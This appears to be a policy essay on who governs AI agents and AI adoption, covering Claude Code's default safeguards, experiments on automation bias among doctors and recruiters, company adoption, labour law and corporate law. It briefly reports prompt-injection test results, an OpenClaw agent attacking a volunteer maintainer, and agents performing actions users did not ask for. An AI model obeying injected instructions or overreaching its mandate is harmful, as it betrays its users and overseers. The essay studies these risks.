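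The available comparison of these modes comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company. It tested resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file so that the agent obeys the attacker. The testers made 720 attempts against each set-up. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without additional safeguards, so on this test the new default added very little to the advantage the models already had. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

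Some defaults depend on where the agent is working. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems. It described a "watch mode" in OpenAI's browser agent that required the user's direct supervision on sensitive pages such as email or banking. Other features let users pause an agent, take over from it, or write rules for when it must ask permission. Feng, Kim and colleagues want regulators to require such features, because a developer might otherwise remove them for convenience, under market pressure, or after testing which version keeps users most active.

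Anthropic removed a safeguard from millions of Claude Code sessions on a week's notice, and no regulator had a say, which is an argument for regulating default settings. But a law requiring an approval prompt before every command would have preserved a safeguard that caught about one dangerous command in seven in Anthropic's test. Regulators would do better to require that safeguards catch a minimum share of dangerous actions, as measured by someone other than the developer, without dictating the design of the prompt.

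Open-source agents give users more control. OpenClaw, the program whose agent attacked a volunteer maintainer in the case that Nguyen and colleagues studied, runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw's maintainers can set defaults, but whoever installs the program can change both the settings and the code, and many users have no administrator above them. The company that trained the underlying model still controls the training, so the company's published rules may be the only ones that apply to all OpenClaw users of that model.

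*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw by what each writer cared about and whether they got it. The writers' concerns clustered around the conditions they had set for the agent, such as what it could reach, what it cost and when it had to ask. They were usually satisfied with what the agent delivered but mostly dissatisfied when they described supervising it. In posts about exposure to risk, the writer's concern was met only 10.7% of the time. People with a complaint may be more likely to post, so these shares do not describe all users. The findings suggest that having to set every limit oneself is a burden, and Anthropic gave the burden of constant decisions as its reason for taking them over.

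### What people say they want to delegate

Usage records show what people did under the settings they had, but surveys can ask what they would prefer. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with some experience of AI. Each judged nine tasks from a set of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than those involving health, mental health or professional matters. In written answers, many favoured what the paper calls bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or keeps the final decision.

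People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, which is consistent with Anthropic's records, where auto-approval rises with experience. People who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it automated. Wheeler and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Shao and colleagues of 844 work tasks in 104 occupations. Workers in that study most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

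These answers seem at odds with a 97% approval rate. People want the final decision, but when a product prompts them for it dozens of times a day, they click yes. The kind of decision may partly explain this. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected 39% of the plans, against 3% of requests to run a single command. Users evidently exercise judgement when the question is large enough. A default that required approval of the plan and left individual commands to the classifier would come closer to bounded autonomy than either of the defaults Anthropic has used. Claude Code already has a plan mode, but users or administrators have to choose it.

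### Governance or a response to habit

The August switch can be read as an act of governance, because Anthropic changed the terms on which a large population hands work to an agent, for reasons it chose and on evidence it gathered, without needing anyone else's agreement. Another reading is that users had already abandoned the old safeguard, by approving everything or turning it off, and Anthropic recognised this and gave them a better one.

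The second reading fits the heaviest users well. Auto mode adds protection for someone who had been running Claude Code with no checks, and it suspends the user's own rules that would have let any command through. The first reading fits newcomers better. In February about four-fifths of their sessions did not run on full auto-approval, and anyone who has signed up since August starts with the opposite setting. Company administrators can have the same effect on a smaller scale, as when the health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

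On the four questions, the developer can clearly change the decision and is entitled to, since it owns the product. It also has a wider view than any hospital or software team, although Anthropic's records cover only its own product and track actions rather than skills. Its incentives are mixed, because a company that sells an agent's work benefits when the agent works longer without stopping but loses customers if the agent deletes their data. Neither incentive gives it much reason to care whether the next generation of programmers can work without the agent.

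The share of users who go back to manual approval would best show how far a default determines what people do. A default that half of new users reversed within a month would appear to have much less influence than one that only 2% reversed. Anthropic's logs should contain this figure, but its August announcement could not include it because auto mode was not yet the default. The older measure, fully auto-approved sessions, is now much less informative. In February, such a session usually meant that a user or administrator had changed a setting, whereas a session in auto mode may now mean only that nobody did.

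## What experiments show about human overseers

Anthropic stopped asking programmers to approve each command because they were approving nearly all of them. In hiring, lending and medicine, laws and company policies still rely on a person who sees the AI's recommendation and is allowed to overrule it. Researchers can test whether that person has real authority by planting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the person rejects.

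### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. An overseer may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or act on wrong advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person has to account for the decision.

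The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that about three-quarters of the studies on the subject found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert players of a question-answering game made both errors while working with AI agents over 24 matches. They passed up correct AI answers in 3.7% of opportunities and accepted misleading ones in 1.5%.

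Much of the older evidence for automation bias comes from people with no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who earn more by working fast, and gave them questions they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that did not find the bias, experts did tasks from their own jobs. Studies of professionals doing something close to their work are therefore the better test.

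### Doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received sound advice from the chatbot, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically serious errors. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the chatbot.

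Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed AI advice scored 14 points lower and ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, by 18.3 points. Patel, who reports these figures in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, attributes the drop to AI exposure, but both groups had access to AI. Because no group worked without it, the gap could reflect harm from flawed advice, help from sound advice, or both.

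The effect was even larger in an experiment on radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

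| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

If the images were equally difficult, a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same in both columns. These radiologists had the facts on the screen, unlike the uninformed manager in Aghion and Tirole's model. The suggestion apparently made them less likely to work out the answer themselves, so software may settle more cases than an overseer's workload alone would predict.

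The figures do not carry over directly to a hospital. Readers might be more careful with real patients, but they would have less reason to suspect a product that errs once in a hundred cases than one that errs in 12 out of 40. The differences by experience matter more for structural risk. The most experienced readers caught more than twice as many errors as the beginners, and the region of forty hospitals stops producing readers with that much experience.

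### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a much larger experiment. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

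About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

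The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. Rejecting much of a system's advice does not cancel its effect, since a shift of five percentage points in one direction would still change 500 of 10,000 loan decisions. The Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

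Participants in a University of Washington experiment followed biased hiring advice much more closely. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports on the experiment, which also used simulated AI advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* says that participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and that the four qualified ones had equal credentials. The 90% and the 55% measure different things, but the experiments' designs may explain why the results differ. The Washington participants had little except the AI's recommendation to separate the qualified candidates. The European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview score, and many had firm views about what they wanted.

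People who have already formed a view often compromise between it and an AI's advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio and then saw an AI recommendation that was either aggressive or conservative. After seeing it, 81% of them revised their choice, and 95% of the revisers moved towards the advice, typically by about half as much as it recommended. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not improve how efficiently they took it. Having to choose first may have helped them keep some independence.

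### What a preset option changes

Overseers work within arrangements that someone else has designed. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports a randomised test of one such arrangement, the starting option. About 4,000 online respondents each considered one imagined decision, such as a bank loan or a fine in traffic court. They were randomly assigned a human or an algorithm as the initial decision-maker, then given information about matters such as cost and speed. The paper's recommendations to policymakers, based on the data, include setting defaults carefully. That is a reason to expect default effects, but the respondents were considering who should judge them in a hypothetical case. An employee deciding how much of her own job to hand over might behave differently.

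Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested different ways to supervise an agent. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds watched an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. An automated reviewer decided for the second group. The third group began by setting standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

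People who wrote rules in advance, with no agent waiting for a decision, blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them, and they then said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 had a person's approval.

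At four rules per person, 140 rules means 35 people, who faced 245 overreaching actions in total. About 60% of those actions went through, so this group, which had to approve each action, stopped roughly 40%. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, although the tasks and the number of prompts differed. The group also stopped about six percentage points more than the automated reviewer, a small difference for groups of this size.

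People who set rules and people who approved every action both had the final say on most of what the agent did, but the protection differed by twenty points between the two groups. Whoever chooses the arrangement therefore has much of the real authority. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment does not show which feature made the difference. People who have already set rules may assume that anything still reaching them is probably acceptable.

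### What helps an overseer

Yan's results show that asking people for fewer decisions is not enough to protect them. Anthropic's testers did refuse less as prompts accumulated, which is a reason to ask less often, but Yan's rule-setters saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18 and protected themselves less well. It also matters which decisions people are asked to make. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer-science students complete five everyday tasks with the agent OpenClaw. The students most wanted to be asked before the agent emailed a professor, rating their wish for approval at 4.65 out of 5. A higher-stakes task whose result they could check worried them less. They cared most about actions that others would see and that they could not undo. Requiring approval only for those actions would match what they wanted, though the experiment did not test whether they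 would have caught a bad email.

Giving overseers better information has had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an agent's steps, and participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly improved. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors saw a model's biased answer and then its reasoning, which did not reduce the answer's influence, although the estimates are extremely imprecise. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work could contain a silent defect. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed it. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while the share of defects they caught varied a lot.

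Sometimes the agent cannot get the missing information either. ScaleX's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 40,000 plays of a game about approving an agent's commands. Some prompts were ambiguous because the danger depended on how the user had set up their computer, which neither the agent nor the prompt showed.

The Pakistani trial is weak evidence against training, because all 44 doctors had taken the course and the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Clinical experience seems to protect against automation bias. Among 20 residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the more senior ones had less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias that junior ones had, though the sample was small and they read written descriptions rather than images. Experience of failure may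 help too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Users who had met a particular failure rated it easier to spot than did those who only thought it plausible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

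The effect of how much time overseers have is harder to judge, because none of these experiments varied it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they checked agents more or less closely depending on time pressure and other factors. If two radiologists split 400 scans evenly over an eight-hour day without a break, each has 2.4 minutes per scan, and a second look at one scan leaves less time for the others.

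An overseer also needs to be able to refuse without being penalised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a design principle that overriding the system should not damage someone's career because her employer measures how many cases she clears. The follow-up interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that the pressure can be subtler. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. In the experiment they could refuse the AI's advice freely and often did, even though this reduced their earnings. But they complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so they had real authority without the feedback that would have taught them to use it well.

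### What a duty of oversight transfers

These experiments last minutes or hours, and twelve choices in one sitting cannot reveal skills being lost over years or behaviour changing after people first use a tool. The radiologists who resisted wrong suggestions had learned to read mammograms before such suggestions were available, and their successors may not have. Medical Economics mentions signs of declining skill among endoscopists who had worked with AI. Behaviour can also drift in either direction over time. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then moved back towards their old habits, according to work by Stevenson cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

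A duty of oversight gives the overseer the right to refuse and makes her the person an investigator will question, but it does not give her the experience to recognise an error, the evidence that would reveal it or the time to look. The employer controls her caseload and training, and the developer controls much of what appears on her screen. She has even less control over agents, because a user who sets a goal also leaves the agent room to decide how to pursue it, as Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out. If the law binds only the overseer, it shifts the blame to her while the employer and developer keep most of the control.

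A duty on the employer would be easier to check. A hospital could slip readings it knows are wrong into the queue, as the researchers did with the 27 radiologists, and report the share its doctors catch. That would show whether the overseers have real authority over individual scans. But they would still see only their own cases, and even catching every error would not add trainees, because overseers do not decide how many the hospital hires.

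## What company surveys and field studies show about deploying organisations

The employer decides whom to hire and what software to buy, but "the employer" can mean a chief executive, a head of department, a purchasing office or a junior employee who opens a chatbot without asking anyone. A rule addressed to one of them may have no effect on what the others do.

### Who decides inside a firm

The share of company leaders who say the chief executive decides on AI depends on the question. *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a survey by BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, found that 72% of 640 chief executives called themselves the main decision maker on AI, twice the share of a year before. For *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), BCG asked 351 chief executives and 274 board members to choose from a list who actually sets their company's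 AI strategy. Only 47% of the chief executives and 39% of the board members chose the chief executive.

In the second survey, about 60% of the chief executives thought their board was rushing the change, and more than a third thought the board overestimated what AI could replace. They believed 35% of their performance review depended on returns from AI, while board members put the share at 27%. In the earlier survey, half of the chief executives believed their job depended on getting AI right.

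Staff often start using AI before their organisation adopts it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in four regions, found that in every region more people used AI than worked for an organisation that had adopted it. Among education workers in the EU, 86% used it and 22% reported that their organisation had adopted it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for companies, found that early-career employees send many more messages than senior ones. Junior staff therefore choose many of the tasks AI is used for, even when executives choose the product.

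Purchasing departments influence which software an organisation buys, but coding agents have begun to weaken that influence. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. One in five respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Disappointing returns seem to matter less. Only 6% of the 2,360 executives in BCG's January survey said their company would cut its AI investment if it failed to pay off within a year.

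### How many firms use AI, and what the figures leave out

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI in any business function. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% did between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms were larger than average, so the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Based on firms' expectations, adoption would reach 22% within six months. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees.

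These figures can't be compared with older ones because the Bureau changed its question in the autumn of 2025. Until then, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The think tank EIG gives 10% for September under the old wording and 17.3% for November under the new one. New adoption over two months can explain hardly any of that increase.

McKinsey's figures are far higher because it surveys different people. The Census sample includes a great many small businesses, whereas 36% of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with more than 1 billion dollars in annual revenue. Nearly nine in ten McKinsey respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Among the large organisations, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents attributed any effect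 on operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025.

Most people who answer such surveys are not the ones whose work changes. Of the 1,490 McKinsey respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 654 were top executives and 195 managed nobody. Among middle managers and staff without management duties, 47% reported at least one bad effect, such as stress or mental fatigue, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. Executives are also poor at forecasting how AI will affect their own workforce. In 2025, 32% expected it to reduce headcount within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. Firms forecast adoption better, at least in the first half of 2025. A Federal Reserve note (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with that.

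The bigger omission is that the Census question doesn't measure how much a firm depends on AI. A firm that drafts its adverts with a chatbot and a firm that has closed its training scheme because software now does the trainees' work both answer yes. Researchers need a company's own records to see what happens to the work itself.

### A target to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He chose to measure productivity in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product. The company put no limit on how much AI its engineers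 could use. The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and based their estimates on the 564 developers active for at least three months.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects other changes at the company, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

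| Comparison | Change in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Average in April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Same developers before and after AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 times |
| The same, after removing whatever affected all developers in a given month | 1.46 times |
| Change linked to the date of the mandate | about 1.1 times |

He and colleagues prefer a figure of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. The order had little direct effect, but it prompted many people to start. Of the 564 developers, 113 never adopted either of the two tools that the researchers tracked. Some employers are stricter. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not take up AI tools.

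The developers don't seem to have gamed the number. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk the median pull request, but it grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues are still cautious because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller estimates, one of them not significant. They describe the company as close to a best case and its results as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was also small in code written before 2022, and a count of pull requests does not measure the value of the new code.

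Code review changed the most. Between early 2025 and the end of the study, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so about nine times as many went without human review. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, and late in the study the company began to let AI approve some changes by itself.

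He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company undid no larger a share of its changes than before, though they point out that this measure would miss slow damage. They add that review spreads knowledge among developers as well as catching faults. If a senior engineer approves a junior's change without comment, the junior learns nothing from the review. The company's target did not cover review, and the number it tracked could not show how review had changed. The researchers recommend that companies with output targets also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly. A chief technology officer could announce both kinds of target together.

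### A bank that changed its mind

Some firms reverse a decision to automate. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot was reducing calls. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

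The bank reversed its decision because the mistake showed within weeks, in calls that somebody had to answer, and because the staff who could see this had a union to press the point. The 45 employees had also not yet left, so they could keep their jobs. A hospital that stops training radiologists has none of these advantages, since the shortage appears years later and the people who could have complained were never hired.

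### Whether competition leaves firms a choice

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to work against firms that keep people involved. If this were already happening, many executives should feel forced to adopt AI, and similar firms should adopt it at a similar pace.

Only a minority of chief executives say they feel pressured to invest in AI. When BCG asked which statement best described how they felt about investing in it, 26% in Britain chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind" and 44% were confident that AI would pay off. The figures were 23% and 52% in the United States, and 3% and 76% in India. This is weaker evidence against the competition argument than it looks, because the argument doesn't require firms to feel pressured. In the example of the hundred firms, each one automated because doing so was profitable. Confident chief executives are no more likely to hold back than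 pressured ones, and may be less likely to.

The differences between firms are better evidence. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reviews studies of who adopts AI. Li and Liu found that Canadian firms adopted it more when they already had complementary capabilities. In Denmark, Pulito and colleagues found that firms with many science graduates were more likely to adopt core AI, while those with many graduates in other fields were more likely to adopt generative AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that among European workers in the same occupation, who had the same scope for using AI, those with more say in how their work was organised were more likely to use it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that adoption rose very fast in technology companies and more slowly, though at an accelerating pace, elsewhere.

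Firms differ a lot in their use of AI, and outside technology most still seem to have time to decide. But a firm without AI may lack the staff to use it rather than be choosing restraint. Firms that hold back also won't be at a competitive disadvantage until AI lowers their rivals' costs, and most of McKinsey's respondents could not yet point to any effect on profit. The present variation is therefore weak evidence of how much choice firms will have once that effect is measurable.

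### What limits the employer's discretion

In Germany, employees can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce a technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021 the act has also explicitly required employers to inform the council in good time of plans to use AI in work processes and to discuss them with it, and the council may bring in an expert at the employer's expense. However, the council can only advise on work processes. It can therefore block software that scores radiologists, but it can't stop a hospital from using software for the first reading of scans if the software doesn't monitor anyone.

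A works council's rights are weakest where employees adopt AI on their own. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found no monitoring because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts.

Unions can go further in a collective agreement. The Writers Guild of America won terms on AI from the Hollywood studios in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. A studio may not require a writer to use AI, and must tell writers when it gives them material that AI produced. The agreement bound the major studios at the same time, so accepting it put none of them at a disadvantage to the others. In the example of the hundred firms, each firm that held back did so alone. Such an agreement works only where a union covers most of an industry, and lasts only as long as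 the union can win the same terms again.

California's Senate Bill 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and must drop the result if that person cannot. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it used the system, and describe the data about the employee if asked. The state's labour commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, with a penalty of 500 dollars per violation. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that protects its members from algorithmic management in some other way.

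California's law may reach many employers. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for managing staff by algorithm, against 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. But National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the statute never defines "primarily relies". The reviewer may also corroborate a decision with the same data that the system used, so an error in the data could mislead both. And since the professionals in the Commission's experiment felt unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines, a reviewer employed by the company may not often overrule its software.

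The law is narrower than the bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025. The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Neither would stop an employer from replacing staff with AI, provided a person made the decision.

A companion law, Senate Bill 951, addresses that question more directly. From January 2027, a Californian employer that announces a mass layoff caused wholly or largely by automation must report how many people it affects, in which occupations, and what technology will do their work. A state agency will publish summaries of these notices, so people outside the firms could begin to add up the figures. The notices cover only people who lose a job, so the forty hospitals, which stopped filling 120 junior posts without dismissing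 anyone, would have had nothing to report.

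## What corporate law, filings and votes show about boards and shareholders

California's notices will reach the public after a company has decided on its layoffs, but its board of directors can act earlier. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and the largest purchases, and decides what executives are paid for. The chief executives in BCG's survey believed that about a third of their performance review depended on returns from AI, and boards set the terms of that review. If a hospital company's board also rewarded its chief executive for every trainee who qualified as a radiologist, the company would probably change its hiring even if its software contract stayed the same.

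### What Delaware law requires of a board

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where judges will not second-guess a business decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. A board may therefore lawfully replace all the company's trainees or keep them all, but it needs a reason connected to the company. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge rejected the argument by craigslist's controlling directors that a measure against a minority shareholder was justified because it protected the site's public-service culture. A hospital company could easily justify keeping its trainees by arguing that it will need radiologists itself.

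Directors' duty of oversight dates from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about 250 million dollars over illegal payments to doctors for referrals. Shareholders claimed that the directors should have noticed. The judge approved a modest settlement, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. In 2006 Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this reasoning and held that directors breach the duty if they never set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

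For years judges dismissed nearly all such claims, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) Delaware's Supreme Court let one go ahead. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers had not passed on reports of contamination. The company answered that it followed government food-safety rules. The court ruled that following those rules did not show that the board was monitoring a risk the judges called "mission critical".

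Suppose one company owns ten of the forty hospitals. Patient safety is central to its business, so its directors need some way of learning how often the scan-reading software misses a cancer. If they receive reports of unlawful and dangerous practice and do nothing, shareholders may have a claim. The disappearance of the trainees is different because it breaks no law and may cost the company nothing for years. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors over the bank's subprime mortgage losses, because the oversight duty does not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk.

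Even if a court treated the shortage as a matter for oversight, it would count only the company's own losses, because shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. At any of the hundred firms in the earlier example, a board that did everything the law requires would attend to only 1% of the damage its firm causes.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. But under Delaware's statute, the directors owe no duty to those people, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike that balance. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form permits directors to weigh public interests but does not make them directly accountable to anyone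 except shareholders.

### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders can put proposals on the company's ballot. Nearly all are requests, so a board may lawfully ignore them even if they win a majority. The best-known proposals on AI came in 2024.

| Company and meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
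| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 16.7% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | about 10% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | Report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 43.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | about 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | about 36% |

All six failed, as did a proposal on training data at Apple in February 2025. The requests for reports at Apple and Netflix came closest to addressing structural risk. The AFL-CIO, the American trade-union federation that made both requests, warned that automation could bring mass layoffs and close whole facilities. But each report would have covered only one company's use of AI, and neither would have required the company to count the skills it was no longer teaching. The vote at Amazon suggests that investors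 were much more willing to ask for a document than to change how a board works.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, decides which shareholder proposals a company may leave off its ballot. To submit a proposal, a shareholder must have held $2,000 of stock for three years, or more stock for a shorter time. Companies may exclude proposals about ordinary business, which covers most decisions on staffing and software, unless the proposal raises a significant policy issue. In February 2025 the SEC's staff went back to judging whether an issue is significant to the particular company rather than to society. This works against anyone worried about cumulative dependence on AI, which may be serious across all companies even if it is slight at each one. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would give no view on most requests to exclude proposals in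 the season ending in September 2026. A company could rely on its own legal judgement, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to sue.

Many investment funds follow the voting advice of two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. ISS judges social proposals case by case, mainly on whether they would protect or increase the company's share value. Under a policy introduced for 2025, Glass Lewis takes a company's oversight of AI into account in its advice on directors only after poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. Both firms therefore look at the company's own losses, much as a Delaware court does. Glass Lewis has said that from 2027 it will stop issuing a single house recommendation and instead help clients apply their own policies.

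### What a vote means when founders hold the majority

Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Class A shares, the kind the public buys, together carry the other 49.9%. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that the founders own only about 10% of the business. The founders' share keeps its 50.1% of the votes even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares.

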